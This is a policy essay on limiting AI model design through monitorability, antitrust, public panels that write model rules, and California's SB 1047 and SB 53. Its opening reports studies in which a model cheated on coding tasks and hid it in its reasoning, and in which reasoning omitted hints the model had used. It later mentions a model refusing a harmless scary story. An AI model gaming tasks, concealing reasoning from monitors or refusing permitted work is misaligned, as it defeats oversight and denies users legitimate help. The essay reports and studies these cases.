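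A third danger comes from trying to improve the reasoning directly, because a developer that penalises a model for expressing bad intentions may end up with a model that hides them. OpenAI researchers showed this in an experiment published in March 2025, using a model that cheated on programming tasks and wrote about doing so in its reasoning. When they penalised it for writing about cheating, it kept cheating but often stopped mentioning it.

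The joint paper recommended that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. These are procedural duties that could lead to a limit on design, but the paper did not propose a minimum score or a ban on any training method. Readable reasoning can also be incomplete. In 2025, Anthropic tested its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model by slipping hints into questions, and the model's reasoning mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where the model had used one.

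OpenAI says it avoids directly rewarding or penalising a model's reasoning, but in 2026 it reported that monitorability had declined in its newest model. A company can evidently follow a rule about training and still lose some of what the rule was meant to protect. A minimum monitorability score would deal with this better, but a company that missed it would have to delay a finished product while its competitors kept selling theirs. The company would want its competitors to accept the same minimum, and such an agreement could be illegal.

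### The carmakers' case of 1969

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", asking whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown by AI developers as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation.

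The government has used this law against an agreement on product design that the companies involved presented as serving the public. In the 1950s American carmakers agreed to share their patents on pollution controls without charging one another royalties. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing the controls and to install them only on agreed dates. Such an agreement would mean that no carmaker had to spend money on cleaner engines for fear that a rival would offer them first.

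Events in California made the allegation plausible. State law required exhaust controls once officials had approved two devices. The carmakers said they could not have their own ready before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices made by outside firms, and the carmakers then fitted controls to their 1966 models.

The carmakers settled later in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on the evidence. The settlement barred them from conspiring to delay pollution controls and ended the patent-sharing agreement. Under an AI agreement, developers would hold back a dangerous capability, whereas the carmakers allegedly held back a safeguard. But companies can describe either kind of agreement as responsible cooperation, and outsiders may not know enough about the technology to tell the difference.

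The agreement might violate antitrust law even if its purpose is good. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that Congress had chosen competition, so the engineers could not defend their ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. An antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case as a reason enforcement agencies should not weigh safety benefits against harm to competition.

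### Whether AI companies need an exemption

In September 2026, four people with paid AI subscriptions brought a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI (under its newer name, SpaceXAI) and Google. They alleged that the companies had made an illegal agreement to slow development after Amodei called for one in an essay and the leaders of the other three publicly agreed. In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) explains that the plaintiffs object to collective restraint, which they say would give them less for their money, but not to a company slowing down on its own. A court would first have to decide whether public statements of support amount to an agreement.

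Amodei had already asked the government, in an essay, for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety, CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports. OpenAI's Lehane said the company needed no waiver for the safety discussions it had been holding with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI was talking about sharing warnings and Amodei also had the pace of development in mind.

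Antitrust officials make roughly the same distinction. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 policy statement in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. Developers could probably share reports of dangerous model behaviour on similar terms. Agreements on capabilities, release dates or the pace of innovation are riskier because companies compete on them. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large firms would use the combination to keep out smaller ones.

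No existing antitrust exemption clearly covers a joint limit on AI design. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and can reduce the damages that partners pay if they lose, but Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a place for a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Congress had still not passed that bill in late November, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. If enacted, the proposal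 would protect the exchange of warnings, but a promise to build models in a certain way would still be open to antitrust challenge.

Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would help companies that wanted to agree on readable reasoning, but it would not stop customers or state governments from suing. The same expert warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The signatories of the September accord promised to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring thinks those meetings could raise antitrust concerns.

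Companies could reduce the risk of making an agreement with competitors by publishing a standard that each firm is free to depart from. But each firm would still be afraid to hold back while its rivals were free not to. A legislature can avoid both problems by imposing the same limit on every developer, since companies then don't need an agreement with each other.

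## Public panels that write rules for AI models

The public had no part in drafting the White House or Seoul pledges. Since 2023, however, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and other companies have asked ordinary people how AI systems should behave, and universities have held their own panels. One experiment used the public's rules directly in training a model. Such rules are a soft design limit, because training makes a forbidden behaviour less likely but does not rule it out. A company can change its own model after consulting the public without any agreement with its rivals, which avoids the antitrust problem, but it can also ignore what the public said.

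### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles in plain English. Its staff compiled the original list from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried letting the public write a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

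A survey company recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that resembled the population in age, gender, income and region, though the company's tools did not let the researchers balance it by race. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot rounds without this filter had attracted spam.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. Each participant had to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding a new one. Together they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and demands that a constitution could not meet,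 such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity.

The researchers did not simply pick the most popular statements. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. For each statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that would agree and multiplied the two shares:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

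If 95 per cent of the larger group and 50 per cent of the smaller group support a statement, about 79 per cent of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 80 per cent in the other (0.72) would have fallen just short.

Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, which made the two lists easier to compare. They merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The final constitution had 75 principles and shared roughly half its concepts with Anthropic's. It put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and more of its principles covered what the model should do than what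 it should avoid. A statement that put the common good ahead of individual rights did not make the list, nor did one that put individual liberty first, because the two groups disagreed about them.

To train a model on such a list, Anthropic has it answer a prompt, criticise its answer against a principle from the list, and rewrite the answer. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. Anthropic uses these choices to train a scoring model, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. The researchers trained two models this way that differed only in their constitutions.

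| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| **General knowledge test (% correct)** | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| **School mathematics test (% correct)** | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| **Helpfulness rating** | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| **Harmlessness rating** | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The ratings use the Elo system from chess. They come from people who chatted with two models at once and picked the better answer. A gap of 22 points means raters preferred the standard model about 53 per cent of the time. The paper labels this row "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, but its discussion treats a higher score as better. On a test of social bias, where lower scores are better, the public model scored lower on all nine dimensions, including disability.

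The two models also answered some questions differently. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it was real, while the standard model declined to take a view. But the public model refused to tell a very scary story about death, apparently because one of its principles was to choose the response that is "least scary". The people who voted for that principle probably did not have requests for scary stories in mind. The public model also claimed to be learning continuously, in line with a principle about learning from mistakes, whereas the standard model correctly said that it did not learn from new experiences. Participants had voted on abstract statements without seeing how a model would apply them.

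Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet tested how closely such a model follows each principle. The experiment shows that public rules can change a model without making it less capable, but it is weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted.

According to their instructions, participants would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". In March 2024, Anthropic said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

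### OpenAI's grants and its survey of 2025

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave, and said it did not intend the results to be binding. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. One winning team used AI to guide small video discussions, and another used it to condense many written opinions into a short list of statements. In January 2024 OpenAI published the lessons and set up a team to continue the work.

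OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares public opinion with the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, and showed them prompts on sensitive subjects. Participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, which the participants did not read, and OpenAI compared the two sets of rankings.

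The ranking model agreed with people about 80 per cent of the time. This figure may overstate how well the Spec matches people's preferences, because OpenAI had already trained the model on data about human preferences, which could itself explain the agreement. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. An automated system looked for patterns and tested new wording, while a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated system missed this preference.

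Staff then reviewed the proposals and accepted some for the next edition of the Spec, both clarifications of wording and changes of principle, and postponed others. OpenAI did not loosen its rules on erotica for adults or on political content tailored to particular audiences. It worried that looser rules on political content could allow mass manipulation. It also pointed out that people had judged each answer in isolation, so those who approved of erotica had not necessarily considered children's safety or users' emotional dependence on a chatbot.

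These are reasonable concerns, and a survey that asks about one answer at a time can't settle them. But OpenAI also said it was less likely to accept changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy. The rules at the top level, which users and outside developers cannot override, are the most like design limits, so the public had the least influence over the limits that matter most. OpenAI did not check with the participants that its final proposals matched what they had meant.

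### A forum on AI agents

Participants in these two projects gave their opinions without discussing them. The political scientist James Fishkin developed a method called Deliberative Polling that adds discussion. Organisers survey a representative sample, give people balanced briefing material, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Issues in Science and Technology's *What Do We Want From AI?* argues that opinions people reach this way are steadier than answers to an ordinary poll, which may change quickly as people learn about a technology.

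In November 2025 Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford held such a forum on AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. It worked with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, and 503 people from the United States and India took part. According to Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. But in discussion they were open to riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or had to ask for approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They also wanted agents to ask about their cultural preferences instead of guessing them from their location or language.

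The discussion produced a fairly precise design limit, a compulsory approval step, under which many people would accept an agent handling their money. An ordinary poll might have found only that people disliked the idea.

Companies may also like the method because discussion can make people more optimistic about AI. A control group that answers the surveys but skips the discussion can show whether the discussion caused the change, but only if enough people stay to the end. Serban reports in *Deliberating AI in India* that 271 of the 570 people in the treatment and control groups of one Indian poll completed the final survey. If people who disliked AI were more likely to drop out, those who remained would be more favourable to AI on average even if nobody had changed their mind.

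### The Swiss assembly

A citizens' assembly usually has fewer members and more time, and the members write recommendations together. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one that a Swiss technical university organised with the University of Geneva. Forty residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days in November 2025. They spent the first day learning about AI and then chose which issues to work on.

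Their 20 proposals, published in February 2026, included a federal AI office, support for people changing careers, stronger copyright, and labels for work made by humans. Most of these concern government and society more than model design. But in their opening statement, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master", the participants also called for limits on AI systems' capacity to make decisions autonomously. This would be a design limit if somebody specified which decisions and how much autonomy, but the statement includes neither detail.

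### What a panel can judge

People are the best authorities on what they will accept from a product, such as whether it should offer political opinions or spend their money without asking. It is harder to say whether a panel could set a limit on how capable AI models may be. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, thinks that assemblies are well suited to deciding what society values and how much risk it will accept, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted properly, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, expertise and sometimes secret information. Xiyue suggests that an assembly decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency.

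Setting a capability threshold requires a value judgement and a technical one. A panel could decide, for instance, that no public model should enable an untrained person to make a dangerous virus, but it would have to rely on specialists to determine which test score indicates that a model can do this. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes a similar division of labour for model behaviour, in which the public states the aims and experts write rules to achieve them.

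The 2023 experiment could not have produced a limit on a model's capabilities. The public constitution tells the model to prefer answers that are less likely to threaten humanity, but this only affects which answer it gives, and its test scores hardly changed. The moderators had a rule against demands that a constitution could not meet, so they would presumably have removed a call for an off switch or a cap on training. Polls on superintelligence can show whether people want a limit on capabilities, but they don't give respondents time to work out where it should be.

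Laypeople can decide on technical limits in the right conditions. The Cambridge review board did this for recombinant DNA research after hearing long testimony, and it could choose from an existing scale of containment levels. An AI panel would need a similar scale, but AI developers still set their own thresholds.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), co-written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, would give an assembly a larger task. It argues that developers and governments would slow down if each could trust the others to do the same, and that evaluators cannot create this trust if the developers hire them and define the risk thresholds. It proposes a global assembly, independent of companies and governments, as a witness that all sides could believe. Independence would help, but a rival government would still want to know who had inspected the computers.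 An assembly could choose the inspectors and the standard they apply, but could not inspect the computers itself.

### Who takes part and who sets the questions

None of these samples fully represents the people AI affects. The 2023 experiment left out Americans who had not followed the news about AI, and OpenAI required its participants to read English. In Switzerland the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses, received 734 replies and found 177 people willing and able to give up four days. These volunteers were more educated than the other respondents and less likely to be on the political right. A weighted lottery for the final forty places corrected part of the imbalance. University graduates made up 44 per cent of all respondents, 49 per cent of the volunteers and 38 per cent of the assembly.

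Even a random sample of forty people has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so a vote by an assembly of that size doesn't reliably measure public opinion. The assembly is useful for the reasons and conditions that its varied members work out together. It is also far more representative than the usual alternative, a few employees of the developer.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that a collective constitution is a kind of majority rule. The 2023 scoring formula partly addresses this, because a statement needed strong support in both groups. But it protects only the groups the software finds. If a minority made up a tenth of each group and unanimously opposed a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and pass. The formula also favours principles too general to offend anyone. The model must then resolve conflicts between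 principles, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

Company control of the agenda is a more serious problem. OpenAI chose the prompts, wrote the answers and built the system that interpreted the Spec. Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* describes the forum's topics as questions the industry was already considering. However, outside groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the forum's briefing material for balance. In the 2023 experiment, anyone could add a statement, and the researchers published the data so that others could repeat the selection.

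These precautions make the answers fairer but don't widen the range of questions. The Swiss participants, who chose their own issues, spent much of their effort on jobs, education and the role of the state, which none of the company projects covered. People also trust an independent host more. In the survey before the assembly, 57 per cent of respondents had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 10 per cent for technology companies.

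### Whether the result binds anyone

No company in these projects promised in advance to adopt what the public decided. Meta describes the agents forum as "public consultation". Public bodies promise little more. A panel of about 150 randomly selected EU citizens gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democracy after a three-month process that also covered AI. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that the Commission said the recommendations would "inform" its work.

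A company can reasonably object that it is legally responsible for its product and can't hand that responsibility to a thousand people who have each spent an hour on a website. It could still promise to publish every recommendation and explain each refusal, as OpenAI partly did. A permanent panel could then check what the company did with the recommendations. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a standing assembly for the United Kingdom. Ballot measures can bind companies directly, but voters can only accept or reject a text someone else wrote.

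Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes requiring any company that wants federal contracts to train a model on one of three constitutions chosen by a council of 100 randomly selected Americans. Council members would serve for two years, after three months of training. They would choose from constitutions submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered at least 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, would check the submissions and evaluate models trained on them.

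Like the recombinant DNA guidelines, the condition would bind only those who needed the money, so a developer with enough private customers could refuse. Frazier expects few to refuse, and thinks large private buyers would come to prefer models that meet the federal standard. The council would still have authority only over how a model behaves, and developers would still decide how capable to make it.

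## California's frontier AI bills

A legislature can require a company to build an off switch into its AI models, a power no public panel has had. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required one for the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires developers to publish their safety plans and report dangerous incidents but leaves the design of the model to them.

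### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing. That much training would take at least a million seconds, or nearly twelve days, in a data centre capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, the size at which the bill began to regulate data centres. The bill's duties also applied to developers who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data), if this cost more than $10 million and passed a computing threshold. These figures measure the computing and money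 used to train a model, so they are only a rough guide to what it can do.

Before training began, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training run, the model and every copy or modified version that the developer controlled. The developer also had to write down when it would carry out a shutdown, and to consider whether a sudden one might disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rented out large data centres also had to be able to cut off a customer's training run.

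Under the bill's second design limit, a developer could not release a model, or use it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The bill did not set a test score at which the risk became unreasonable. Each developer would write its own safety protocol, and a court might later have to decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care, partly by comparing its protocol with those of its rivals.

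The bill would have let the state's attorney general sue for damages and for a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 per cent for later violations. The first penalty could have reached about $10 million for the cheapest covered model and $100 million for a model that took $1 billion of computing to train. The bill would also have required yearly independent audits from 2026 and incident reports within 72 hours, and it would have protected employees who reported dangers.

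### The amendments of summer 2024

The Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May, but many companies disliked it. In a letter of 23 July to the chair of an Assembly committee, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it stood and listed the changes that would win its support. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue a company for poor precautions before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities when first applying it to a product launch. Anthropic wanted each company to write its own plan and to share liability if a defect in the plan contributed to a catastrophe.

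Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. Calvin lists the changes on behalf of one of the sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, but he often attributes them only to "stakeholders". Anthropic's letter and Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) make it possible to attribute most of the main changes more exactly.

| Earlier text | Final text | Who had asked or objected |
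|---|---|---|
| State can seek penalties before any harm | Penalties only after harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic |
| New Frontier Model Division issues guidance | Existing state agency does so, under a nine-member board | Anthropic and others worried about bureaucracy |
| "Reasonable assurance" of safety | "Reasonable care" | Academics at Caltech; Anthropic |
| Lying in a safety certificate is perjury | Civil liability only | Anthropic; start-up investors |
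| Developer specifies tests before training | Developer records tests before release | Anthropic |
| Shutdown duty might reach published models | Duty covers only models the developer controls | Open-source developers; Fei-Fei Li of Stanford |
| No permanent spending floor for fine-tuning | Permanent floor of $10 million | Open-source developers; Anthropic |
| Uniform price schedules for models and computing | No such rule | Anthropic; start-ups and larger companies |

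The objections to the shutdown requirement came from people who publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Li, a prominent AI researcher, said the requirement would kill open-source AI, because developers can't switch off copies on other people's computers. An amendment in June had already limited the duty for copies, but it still referred to "a covered model" without saying who had to control it. Brookings thinks this ambiguity may have caused some of the confusion. The August text removed it, so the shutdown requirement no longer applied where stopping a model would be hardest. Developers still had to take reasonable care before publishing a model. A jury might have found it careless to publish a dangerous one, since people could strip the safeguards from some open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

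Opponents also won changes to clauses they had described wrongly. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, promoted the claim that programmers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, although perjury requires knowingly making a false statement. Caltech researchers objected that developers could not guarantee safety, but the bill said that "reasonable assurance" did not mean full certainty. Brookings expected the new standard, "reasonable care", to be less rigorous but more predictable, because courts have applied it for centuries.

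The limit on penalties weakened the bill the most. A company could no longer be fined for skipping its tests unless someone had been hurt or was about to be. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop a violation before any harm occurred. Anthropic thought this power left too much room for overreach.

In a second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told the governor that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this. Wiener had kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days, and the identity checks on customers who rented large amounts of computing power. He had also kept most of the whistleblower protections, which Anthropic thought too broad.

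Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account (Los Angeles Times, 2024), but they won over few other opponents. OpenAI came out against the bill the same week. In a letter to the speaker of the Assembly, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems" with how the bill was constructed. The sponsors of the 1994 telephone wiretap law had reached terms with most of the main parties before it passed. Wiener, by contrast, made large concessions to one company and won its cautious approval, while most of the industry kept lobbying the governor.

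The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by about three to one, and the Senate approved the amended text the next day. Scientists were divided. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, calling the bill "a very sensible approach". Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for that work, also supported it. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it. In September at least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including some whose employers opposed the bill, signed a letter asking Newsom to approve it.

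### What the polls asked

Both sides claimed public support. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, put support among Californians at about 59 per cent in July, 65 per cent in early August and 70 per cent by the end of August. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 per cent in favour and 46 per cent against.

Most of this difference probably comes from the wording. The Institute's last poll described a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophes if they failed to take "appropriate precautions". It mentioned no costs. The Chamber described fines of tens of millions of dollars for "small startup companies" that disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and added that firms might leave California. Critics called the Chamber's wording badly biased. It was also misleading, because a small start-up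 would have had no duties as a developer unless it spent more than $100 million on training a model or $10 million on fine-tuning one.

Two of the bill's sponsors commissioned polls that found 77 and 78 per cent support, after questions that mentioned biological weapons and attacks on the power grid. They are decent evidence that people like the idea of safety testing when someone describes it to them. None of the questions mentioned the shutdown requirement, so the polls don't show whether the public would have insisted on keeping it.

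### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and rejected the view that California should leave the matter to the federal government. But he thought a law that covered only the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

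An early version of the bill dealt with part of this problem. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and also models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well. Wiener later added the $100 million minimum so that small companies would not fall under the law as computing became cheaper. The final text let a state agency revise the number of operations every year, but not remove the minimum cost. That minimum left the gap that the governor gave as a reason for his veto.

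Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, and applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions. This is an argument for limiting how AI is used instead of how it is built. It works well for systems such as those that screen job applicants, where the danger depends on what an employer does with them. It is weaker for the harms SB 1047 covered, since a model that can help someone build a weapon has that ability even if most customers use it to write emails.

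His third objection was that the bill was not based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. GZERO Media quotes Wiener calling the veto a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". Wiener also said the veto left companies with no binding restrictions. He dismissed the claim that the bill lacked an empirical basis, pointing to the leading AI researchers who had helped shape it.

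### The governor's working group

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), Newsom announced on the day of the veto that he had enlisted experts to help the state write better rules. Three people led the resulting working group: Li; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computing dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Li had campaigned against SB 1047 and was running an AI start-up. None of the bill's best-known scientific supporters helped lead the group. When Cambridge set up its review board for recombinant DNA, the city manager avoided people who had already taken sides. Newsom did not, which gave critics a reason to doubt the group before it had written anything.

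The group published a draft in March 2025, took comments, and issued its final report that June. It used existing research on AI, developers' published test results, and the history of other industries, and ran no experiments of its own. Tobacco and oil companies had known more about the harm their products caused than they told the public, which the group took as a reason to require disclosure. The early internet showed how hard it can be to change a technology's basic design once people depend on it. The group also reported that evidence of AI's possible contribution to biological weapons, and of models behaving deceptively, had grown in the three months since its draft.

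The group mainly recommended ways to make AI development more transparent. It said developers should disclose their safety practices and test results, and outside researchers should be able to examine models without fear of being sued. Employees who reported dangers should have legal protection, and the state should collect reports of serious incidents. The group summed up this approach as "trust but verify". It did not endorse any particular bill or propose an off switch or a limit on capability.

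This approach tries to solve what the California Legislature, in an analysis of the next bill, calls the "evidence dilemma". A state may impose useless rules if it acts early, or act too late if it waits for proof. Better information helps with both problems, but only if someone uses it in time. The group could also have drawn a different conclusion from its internet example. If early design choices are hard to reverse, there is a case for requiring a few safe ones at the start.

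### SB 53

Wiener used the report as the basis for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect in January 2026. Wiener's office described it as enacting the working group's recommendations.

The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties fall on those with annual revenues above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, they must publicly report its risks and whether outsiders helped assess them. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

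Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger. They may not punish employees who report a catastrophic risk, and large developers must provide an anonymous channel for such reports. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a violation.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
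|---|---|---|
| **Shutdown** | Developer must be able to stop the model | Developer explains how it would respond to an incident |
| **Dangerous models** | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Developer publishes its own risk assessment |
| **Safeguards** | Reasonable care, which a court can judge | Developer follows the plan it has published |
| **Independent audit** | Every year from 2026 | None |
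| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| **Maximum first penalty** | 10% of training cost, so at least $10 million | $1 million |

The first three rows show how limits on design became duties to follow a process. Under SB 53, the state can punish a company for breaking its own published plan. This improves on the voluntary pledges, but the company can still rewrite the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, but did not require the company to keep it.

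Legislators weakened the bill again shortly before passing it. Amendments removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections (California Legislature, 2025). For a company at the new threshold, the maximum penalty is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue. The law also stops cities and counties from setting their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models, so no Californian city could now regulate that risk the way Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated recombinant DNA research in 1977.

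Anthropic supported SB 53 and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Anthropic argued that several companies already did most of what the law required, but that without a law they might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups welcomed the late amendments but still opposed the bill without further changes. They wanted companies to have 60 days to correct violations before facing penalties, and better protection for trade secrets.

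They also used the working group's report against the bill. The group had advised against thresholds based on a company's size, because small firms can build powerful models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. SB 53 used a revenue threshold anyway. Newsom had made much the same objection to SB 1047, but he signed SB 53.

### New York, Illinois and California's later laws

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. The amendments removed the ban on release and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million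 for later ones. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Audits made more progress. In July 2026 Illinois adopted SB 315, which requires the safety audits that California had dropped. On 9 September Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set out a framework for independent audits of AI systems. SB 813 was called the Voluntary AI Standards Act when the state Senate first passed it, by 31 votes to 7. According to *CA Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, panels of experts, academics and officials would have written safety standards under that version and certified developers against them. A new state commission would have approved the panels.

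Such panels could supply agreed standards for auditors to check models against, which SB 1047 lacked. The standards could even include an off switch. But certification is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the standards can decline to seek it, and federal pre-emption could override the state laws.

### A sound start or a concession to industry

Supporters of California's approach can argue that a modest law in force is better than a strict one that a governor vetoes. Incident reports and published test results should also help legislators write more exact limits later. The rules for recombinant DNA, by contrast, started strict and were loosened later. Starting with weak rules is less burdensome if the danger turns out to be small, but it is a worse choice if the first serious accident can't be undone.

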